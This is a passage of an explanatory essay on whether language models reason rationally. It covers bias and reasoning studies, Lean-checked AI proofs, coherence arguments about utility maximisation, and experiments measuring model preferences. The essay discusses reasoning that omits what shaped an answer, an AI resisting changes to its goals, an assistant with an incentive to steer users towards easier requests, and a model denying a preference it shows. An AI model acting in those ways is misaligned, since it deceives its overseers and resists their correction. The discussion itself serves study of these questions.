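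Reasoning helps with some biases, such as the social biases that Apsel and Jones measured in the Claude and OpenAI models. Kraishan cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models were, but had no comparable advantage on other biases.

### Problems with a correct answer

The benefits are much larger when a series of steps can lead to a definite answer. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measured irrationality as a shortfall:

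shortfall = (average value of a rational reasoner's answers) − (average value of the model's answers)

Qian and He scored each mathematical problem 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They assumed that a rational reasoner would always be correct, so a model's shortfall from that standard is its error rate. Tülu 3, a small open model with 8 billion weights, got 86% of primary-school word problems wrong when it had to answer at once. Its error rate fell to 15% with 256 tokens of reasoning, but only to 12% with 2,048. On harder competition problems, the small models failed almost every time however much they wrote, and even OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 43% wrong.

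"Irrationality" is a harsh name for this, because the measure doesn't distinguish a reasoner that neglects what it knows from one that finds the problem too difficult. A pupil who fails an olympiad problem is not irrational. But the experiment shows that written reasoning can greatly improve answers, up to a point.

Newer models also solve the classic puzzles on which earlier ones made the same errors as people. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1, with and without written reasoning. The models were almost perfect on most of the famous probability paradoxes, but their performance dropped by more than 20% on average when the researchers put the same mathematics into a different story.

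The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems whose intuitive answer is wrong, although many of those problems needed only elementary probability. Written reasoning made much more difference on the counterintuitive problems than on the exercises. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 84%.

One of the disguised puzzles shows how a famous answer can mislead a model. In the original, the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that hides an animal and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that only the contestant can recognise, and she wants the valuable sheep. The host opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, choosing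 at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

She should now keep her door. If she first picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If she picked the car, he would have done so only half the time, and if she picked the ordinary sheep, he could not have done so. Each first pick had a probability of 1/3, so the probability that she already has the valuable sheep is

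(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

Several models answered that she should switch. They strongly associated doors and hosts with switching, and did not correct for the changed facts. Similarly, Song and colleagues report in their survey that cognitive biases that developers reduce in one context often return in another.

Written reasoning did not clearly protect models from bad suggestions. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the prompt, accuracy fell by 11% of its previous level. It fell by 34% when they also included an argument for that answer written by another model. Every model was affected. A long chain of reasoning is also an argument written by a model, so a plausible mistake near the start may cause errors in later steps in the same way.

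These results may differ from Kraishan's because the tasks differ. Working through the three-door puzzle case by case gives a number that contradicts the intuitive answer. No such calculation exists for deciding what percentage of a budget to allocate, so someone could write several paragraphs without finding a reason to ignore the anchor.

### What the written steps leave out

Inspecting a model's reasoning steps may not reveal a bias, because the steps may omit what influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their written explanations gave other reasons. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in reasoning models in 2025. Kraishan notes that when hints changed those models' answers, the models mentioned the hints less than half the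 time.

A hint in the prompt can make a model more likely to give a particular answer even when none of its written reasoning steps mention the hint. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check does little to prevent this, because the training rewards a correct final answer whether or not the steps explain it. An anchor could likewise shift a model's estimate of a house price while its written steps cover only the garden and the local schools.

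The steps still help produce the answer, or Tülu's error rate would not have fallen so far when it could write more of them. But they can be part of the computation and still give an incomplete account of it, and researchers dispute how incomplete. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) locates the reasoning in the network's internal activity rather than in the text. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that the text can be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in this sense. Any single percentage for how often models leave out the true cause needs caution, because the figure depends on how it is measured (*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026).

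### Generate and test

An exact check of the answer avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the answer. In a method called *generate and test*, a learned system proposes candidate answers and a separate procedure accepts or rejects each one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. An exact check rejects every wrong answer, even if the system's proposals are nearly always wrong.

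Repetition then makes up for unreliability. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or about 99.4%. Researchers call this quantity pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts.

Attempts that share a bias are not independent. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success per attempt on one problem in ten, and no chance on the other nine because it always starts from the same wrong idea. Its average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve only about 10% of the problems. The checker discards the wrong answers but cannot supply the idea the model lacks.

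Without an exact checker, a developer can take the most common of several answers. This works when correct answers agree and mistakes are scattered. When Qian and He increased the number of votes from 2 to 32, Tülu's error rate on a set of mathematical problems fell from 33% to 18%. But voting makes a bias worse when most of the answers share it. If a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers will be wrong about 98% of the time.

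Using a language model as the judge has a similar weakness. Qian and He scored models' conversational answers against reference answers, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's answers scored 0.69 when it judged them itself and 0.50 when a larger model did. All four models in the comparison scored themselves higher than the outside judge did. Consulting a judge more often gives a more precise estimate of its judgment but, as Qian and He point out, cannot remove its bias.

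### AlphaProof and OpenAI's manuscripts

Mathematics has some of the best exact checkers. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The check is purely rule-based and works the same way whether a person or a neural network found the proof.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a neural network suggests proof steps, a search program explores where they lead, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. DeepMind trained the network by reinforcement learning on proofs that Lean had accepted, so Lean's checks also improved the network's later suggestions. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, which brought the combined score to the standard of a silver medal. People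 had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

By 2026, companies were applying learned systems to unsolved problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, far more than the few hundred tokens in much of Kraishan's experiment. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

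A reader who trusts Lean knows that the formal theorem is true in that 42% of cases, but otherwise depends on the judgement of the model and whoever reviewed the work. In February, OpenAI wrote of an earlier set of proofs that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review" (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

Selecting the best of many attempts makes the review especially important. In an invented example, a model attempts 4,000 problems and finds valid proofs for 300. Lean would reject the other 3,700 attempts, but if reviewers mistakenly accept 3% of them, 111 faulty proofs will join the 300 valid ones, and more than a quarter of the published proofs will be wrong.

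The error rate is unknown, but the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, so the three failures were not independent. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

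On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, some of which outsiders could check much more fully than others. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the text and a Lean version, and that two of the researchers who devised the hypothesis were helping to examine the proof. Another was a claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it. Until others can read the proof, they have to trust OpenAI, its model and the committee.

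### What a checker cannot settle

Lean verifies the theorem written in the code, which may not be the one somebody had in mind. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so by convention 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a false statement about subtraction into a true theorem with a valid proof.

A model can also change a proof while translating it into formal code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty argument into Lean. The theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, is true, but the argument wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. The model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted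 the result. A user who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid motion, announced in September 2026. For example, one estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. The researchers claim only that the Lean code does not verify the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The mismatches therefore probably don't invalidate the result, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof still have to check it themselves.

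A better translator would help but might not remove every error. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in all cases. Like the theorems about Bayesian networks, their claim concerns the hardest cases, and mathematicians resolve ordinary ambiguities every day. But it means no automatic translator can guarantee a faithful version of every text.

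Formal checking also cannot show whether a true theorem is new, important or worth proving. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. Checking that a proof is valid does not reveal this. Infobae reports that some mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain questions in the October manuscripts, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, a bias in how the model selects questions could shape a whole body of correct work.

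Outside mathematics, exact checkers usually cover only part of a problem. A program can confirm that a holiday rota covers every shift and gives each employee two weeks off, but hundreds of rotas may pass this test. Someone still has to decide whether parents should have priority in August or people who worked last Christmas should choose first. If a language model decides, its associations about parents, seniority or fairness can influence which of the valid rotas it chooses.

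## Whether greater capability pushes an AI towards rational choice

Developers correct models by adding longer reasoning and proof checkers. Some AI alignment researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable AI would correct its own irrational habits, because they would keep it from achieving some of its goals. If they are right, the biases that models learn from human text may be temporary.

The argument seems to begin with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that systems which improve themselves converge on a design that comes from John von Neumann's work on economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described several "drives", tendencies that he said will appear in advanced AI of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He predicted that a self-improving system will clarify its goals, express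 them as a utility function (a rule that scores each outcome by its value to the system), and then try to act as a rational economic agent would. He argued that a system without such a function has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit.

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects any strong and general process of improvement, including ordinary training, to remove behaviour that is plainly worse than an easy alternative. This does not require the AI to redesign itself. Nor does anyone have to recognise the behaviour as irrational, as long as particular cases of it cause obvious losses.

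### The axioms of expected utility

In these arguments, a rational agent is one that maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s which preferences fit this description. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Below, *X* ≽ *Y* means the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* means it strictly prefers *X*. The lottery *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* gives *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise, where *p* is between 0 and 1.

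| Axiom | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* | The agent can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z* | The rankings never run in a circle |
| Independence | If *X* ≻ *Y*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* | Adding the same chance of something else to both sides doesn't change the preference |
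| Continuity | If *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Z* for some *p* and *q* between 0 and 1 | A small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth taking for the best one, and a large enough risk is not |

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that

*X* ≽ *Y* exactly when E[*u*(*X*)] ≥ E[*u*(*Y*)]

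The agent only has to choose as if it assigned a utility to each outcome. It doesn't need to store these numbers, and doubling them all would leave its choices the same.

People often violate the axioms. In a simplified version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of $5 million is 1, the first choice requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 0.9. The second requires half of that utility to be less than 0.45, which means the utility must be less than 0.9, so no number meets both conditions. Together the choices violate the independence axiom, because each gamble in the second pair gives a 50% chance of the corresponding option in the first pair and otherwise nothing.

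### Money pumps

The theorem describes what follows from the axioms, but not why an agent should obey them. Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue that an agent should obey them to avoid a *money pump*, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays a trader $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. The agent holds A again and is $3 poorer. A hundred rounds would cost it $300. The car buyer whose rule of thumb ran in a circle could lose money to a dealer in the same way. Decision theorists call the agent's strategy *dominated*, because another available strategy, keeping A, is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

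The choices in Allais's problem also allow a money pump, which Yudkowsky describes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A switch has two settings, A for $1 million and B for a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts at A. A coin toss will decide whether the player gets what the switch offers or nothing. Before the toss, the player prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so he pays a penny to move the switch to B. If he wins the toss, he prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so he pays another penny to move the switch back to A, where it would have been if he had paid nothing.

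A capable agent might see the trader's plan in advance. In the first example, it could stop after buying C, but only by refusing to swap C for B even though it prefers B. An agent with circular preferences must therefore either risk the loss or act against one of its own preferences. This makes the money pump a strong argument against circular preferences, but it is a weaker argument for the other axioms.

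### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes a claim often made in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" show any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about losses. The Dutch Book theorems do concern losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

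Thornley doubts the completeness axiom most. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot will make the agent choose that one. But a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one gap violates completeness.

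An agent with gaps in its preferences can also face a money pump. Suppose it owns the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between that pair and the album. It might trade the pair for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But its preferences don't force it to make the second trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Unlike the agent that stopped halfway round a circle, it hasn't acted against any of its preferences. Thornley proves that the policy always works this way if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later.

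The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has defended all four axioms with money pumps, holds that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, so options it refused earlier should not matter. Thornley replies that the dispute about AI is over what advanced systems will do. A system has good reason to remember what it refused if doing so protects it from losses. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

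Many readers of Thornley's essay objected to its title. One commenter proved a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and no sequence of moves can pump money out of it. If it would pay to move from one situation to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to return to the first, because otherwise repeating the three moves would drain its money. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every move has no gaps in its preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility.

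A more damaging reply is that exact theorems may not matter much. Another commenter imagined a very powerful AI that obeys the axioms in everything except one trivial matter that never comes up. Strictly, this AI has no utility function, but in practice it behaves as Omohundro predicted. Thornley has shown that an agent can avoid exploitation without complete preferences, but not whether the gaps in a real system's preferences would be large enough to change its behaviour.

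Gaps in an AI's preferences may also be desirable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people's preferences have gaps because some values are hard to compare. An assistant with a complete ranking of careers might steer its user towards the top one before she had decided what she wanted. By the paper's standard, an assistant that left the question open would serve her more faithfully.

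### The price of consistency

Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* questions whether an agent that can be exploited is therefore incompetent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise his objection as being that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. For example, an agent with 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs to compare, before it considers any gambles among them. If its inconsistencies lose it $30 a year and finding them all would take $500 worth of computing, it does better to stay inconsistent. Camara also proved that consistent choice is intractable for some goals.

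A trader who finds that an agent's preferences are circular can exploit them thousands of times. The agent could prevent most of the loss with a simple rule to stop trading whenever it is about to buy back something it has just sold, without examining its other preferences. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason to block large, repeated losses, but much less of a reason to make every preference consistent.

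Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence would take too much computation. Suppose an AI says that a mathematical conjecture has a 30% chance of being true. Asked next about the chance that the conjecture and a certain helpful lemma are both true, it says 40%, because the lemma has suggested a proof. The two answers break the conjunction rule, although the AI may never have held both opinions at once. He therefore claims only that people will be unable to predict any large inconsistency in a sufficiently optimised agent. He argues that the agent can also find any error simple enough for a person to foresee, and will have reason to remove it if it does enough damage for a person to care about.

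Today's models don't meet that description. Kraishan could predict that an irrelevant number would shift all seven tested models' estimates towards it. Yudkowsky can answer that these models are not yet sufficiently optimised. That may be true, but without a separate way to measure whether a model is sufficiently optimised, no failure by an existing system can count against his claim.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes *logical induction*, a standard of rationality that a limited reasoner can meet. A program sets prices for unproved mathematical statements, as if they were shares, and revises the prices as proofs arrive. To meet the standard, the program can make mistakes that traders profit from, but it must not allow unlimited profits to any trader who computes reasonably fast and takes limited risks. This makes precise the idea that a capable reasoner leaves no inconsistency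 open to endless exploitation, though it concerns beliefs about mathematics and not preferences.

Developers may even want an AI to break an axiom. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training systems with absolute prohibitions, such as one against killing, that no benefit can outweigh. Since almost any act carries some risk of death, these systems ignore risks below a threshold. In one example, an agent points a revolver at a woman, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Firing the loaded chamber would kill her but prevent many other deaths, so an agent that knew this chamber was in place would not fire, because of the prohibition. Firing an empty chamber would only frighten her, so an agent that knew the chamber was empty would not fire either. But an agent that didn't know should fire if a 1% risk of killing falls below its threshold, because the possible benefit is so large. Together,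 these choices violate the independence axiom. Barrington nevertheless claims that such systems would not behave irrationally or face pressure from their surroundings to drop their prohibitions.

### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different problem, that having a utility function may not rule out any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. The agent that paid $3 to get A back may have wanted that series of trades. A model whose estimates follow a wheel of fortune may be maximising how closely its estimates match the wheel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that even an "agent" that does nothing can count as a utility maximiser.

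A money pump shows that an agent is making a mistake only if we already know something about what the agent wants. Yudkowsky's standard example is a traveller who pays $50 for each of three taxi rides between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose and ends up where she started. Arbital's version explicitly assumes that she consistently prefers to keep her money. If she enjoys taxi rides, spending $150 on them need not be a mistake.

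Coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, but in her reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards it. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her claim is easier to defend than the claim that such behaviour is inevitable, but a pressure can be weak, and other pressures can oppose it.

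One way to test the claim is to allow only simple goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a pattern of behaviour is to come from an agent pursuing a randomly chosen goal with how likely it is to come from random behaviour. A high ratio of the first to the second suggests that the agent has a goal. A stricter version uses goals that give rewards in only a few situations, so the agent has to plan for them. In artificial worlds with ten states and four possible actions, behaviour that scored as more goal-directed tended to reach more states and stay put less often. Xu and Rivera also tried the method on an old language model, Llama 2 7B, with encouraging but preliminary results. Nobody can yet use such a measure to show that more capable commercial models are more goal-directed.

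### What training reward removes

Even if no theorem makes rationality inevitable, training reward, selection by users and markets, and self-modification could still push AI systems towards it. Arbital mentions several such pressures together, but these three remove different errors.

Reinforcement learning removes errors that lower the score. If a model is scored on the money left in its budget at the end of a task, training will make it less likely to pay for taxi rides that end where they started. Errors that don't affect the score can persist however long the model is trained. For example, when a model chooses what share of a budget to allocate and no correct answer exists, an automatic check cannot penalise it for anchoring.

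A badly chosen score can reward irrationality. Suppose a model has good reason to be 70% confident in a forecast. If training penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), an honest answer of 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty has an average penalty of 0.30, so training rewards the honest answer. But if human raters see only the forecast and give confident answers higher marks, training will reward false certainty. More training would make this error worse, as would a model that is better at finding what raters like.

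### What users and markets select

Users and companies drop systems that visibly lose them money, so a purchasing agent that fell for a money pump would probably not last long. This pressure is weaker when customers cannot see the error, make the same error themselves, or learn about it late. For example, a trading bot might earn $1 million in 19 years out of 20 and lose $50 million in the other. It would lose an average of $1.55 million a year, yet have about a 60% chance of getting through its first ten years without a losing year. Investors could choose it over a more prudent rival for a decade.

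Levine points out that competition can lead firms to delegate decisions to a profitable bot even when its creators cannot explain how it makes money, because firms that refuse fall behind. The market then selects for results, which may come from sound reasoning, a lucky habit or a risk that nobody has noticed. He also describes recommendation systems that developers want to benefit users but judge by the time users spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or misinformed can do well by that measure. A system that exploits its users' biases may succeed in such a market, and market pressure would not correct a similar bias in the system itself.

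In work cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, economists have also found that competitive markets can protect people whose preferences break the axioms (Laibson and Yariv) and that such preferences can survive evolution (von Widekind). Competition might help by lowering the fees traders charge. If one trader charges $1 a swap to lead an agent in a circle, a rival can offer the same swaps for 50 cents. Others can undercut the rival until the fees barely cover their costs, so the agent loses very little even though its preferences are still circular.

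### What an AI would change in itself

In Omohundro's original argument, the pressure towards rational choice comes from self-modification. An AI that finds it has spent $150 travelling in a circle could change the preferences that led it to do so. Unlike a trainer or a customer, it could in principle inspect every decision it makes. But it would have to recognise the loss using the same judgement that may be at fault. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own answers much higher marks than a larger model did. An AI with a similar bias might examine its reasoning and approve of it.

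An AI that finds an inconsistency must still decide how to resolve it. As Yudkowsky notes, someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings could put them into six consistent orders, and any of them would stop the money pump. Suppose that a hiring system ranks a man above an equally qualified woman when it reads their names first, and the woman above the man when it reads their records first. It could become consistent by always following the records or by always following the names, but always following the names would make the prejudice permanent.

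An AI that modifies itself may also protect whatever it counts as a goal. Omohundro expected almost all advanced systems to guard their utility functions against change. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Letting somebody change that goal would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist. The same reasoning applies to a bias that has become part of what an AI wants. Better evidence might lead a model to correct an overestimate of the danger of acting, but it would not give a model that values inaction for its own sake a reason to change.

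An AI's ability to modify itself also depends on whether its developers allow it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that they might build a very capable system from fixed algorithms and enormous computing power, while preventing it from altering itself or building successors. Such a system could keep inconsistencies that a self-improving one would remove.

### Consistent pursuit of a bad goal

Tarsney assumes in his paper that an AI maximises expected utility, although he doubts the argument that sure losses will force it to. He stresses that this assumption is about *instrumental* rationality, or how well an agent pursues its goals, and that it allows any ranking of outcomes. The *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is roughly the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection. If it is correct, an AI could be excellent at planning and have no interest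 in human welfare.

Better planning can make a badly specified goal more harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that earns a reward for carrying out whatever instruction its user gives. It adds up these rewards over time:

*U* = *R*(*s*₁, *c*₁) + … + *R*(*s*_T, *c*_T)

Here *s* is the state of the world at each step and *c* is the user's current instruction. Within a single task, the assistant behaves as the user wants. But it also gains when its instructions are easier to satisfy, so it has an incentive to persuade the user to ask for less. An assistant that considered each task separately would have less complete preferences and no such incentive, and the user would be better off.

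Consistent choices can still be prejudiced. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, with $100 million to spend on saving lives. If Robert pays $1 million for one child's liver transplant but refuses $10,000 for hygiene training that would save 100 people, he could save more lives with the same money. To save the most lives, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life. But Robert might value girls' lives more than boys'. As long as he always trades one against the other at the same rate, no rearrangement of his budget could save more children of one sex without losing some of the other. He would pass every test of coherence, and the risk of being money-pumped would give him no reason to treat boys and girls equally.

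## How consistent the preferences and the errors of current models are

A prejudiced agent like Robert can pass every test of coherence, but that doesn't show whether real AI models would. Researchers can offer a model many choices and check whether its answers fit a single ranking, or give it the same task many times and check whether it fails in the same way each time. So far, models' choices have been fairly consistent, but their failures on hard tasks have varied from one attempt to the next.

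### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options, to estimate how often a model chose each outcome. In such studies, a "preference" is a steady tendency to choose one outcome over another, whether or not the model wants anything.

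They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose an apartment in New York has an average utility of 1.6 and a kayak has 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The difference between the averages is 1.4 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the language model should choose the apartment about 92% of the time. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that weren't used to fit them, the choices probably reflect a single ranking. These predictions were more accurate for more capable language models.

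Circular preferences also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes in the largest models. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce them in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. GPT-4o's rankings also stayed much the same across seven languages, when the question contained typing errors, and when it appeared in the middle of unrelated software logs.

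The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility, in that the utility they assigned to a lottery was nearer to the expected utility of its prizes. This is some support for the prediction that AI becomes more coherent as it becomes more capable, but the comparison was between different models, all from 2024 or earlier, and did not follow one system as it improved.

A model's preferences can be consistent and still be objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this preference when asked about it directly.

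As models got larger, they discounted future money more like people do and less like the textbook ideal, which is to discount by a fixed percentage a month. An agent that discounts this way never changes its plans merely because time passes. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later fitted a *hyperbolic* curve much better than a fixed-percentage one, as people's choices often do. A hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens.

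Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It takes $1,000 now over $1,080 in a month, which it values at only $982. But if both payments are a year further off, it values them at $455 and $470, so it plans to wait for the larger one. When the year is up, it will take the smaller one instead. The experiment always compared a later sum with money now, so it did not test for such reversals directly. But the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, so on this point greater capability did not bring the models closer to the ideal.

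### Six tests with investment portfolios

Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, examined how the order affects the answers. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. For example, a model might choose between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

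Buchanan and Foster checked six conditions:

- *Completeness*: the model answers with one of the letters on offer.
- *Reflexivity*: if A and B are the same portfolio, both letters are equally likely.
- *Monotonicity*: the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk.
- *Transitivity*: its preferences do not run in a circle.
- *Continuity*: if one portfolio improves gradually from worse than another to better, the model passes through a point of indifference.
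- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others doesn't change the odds between those two.

Completeness in this sense is much weaker than the completeness axiom of expected utility theory, because a model can answer every question with a letter and still have gaps in its preferences.

All twelve models had a perfect score of 1 for monotonicity and continuity. For transitivity, eleven scored between 0.957 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The scores for reflexivity and for irrelevant alternatives were far lower, as this selection shows.

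| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

A reflexivity score near zero means the model almost always gave the same letter when the two portfolios were identical. This costs an investor nothing, since either answer buys the same portfolio, but it could matter when two different portfolios are almost equally good. A seller who knew of the habit might be able to exploit it just by listing their own product in the favoured position, without needing a money pump.

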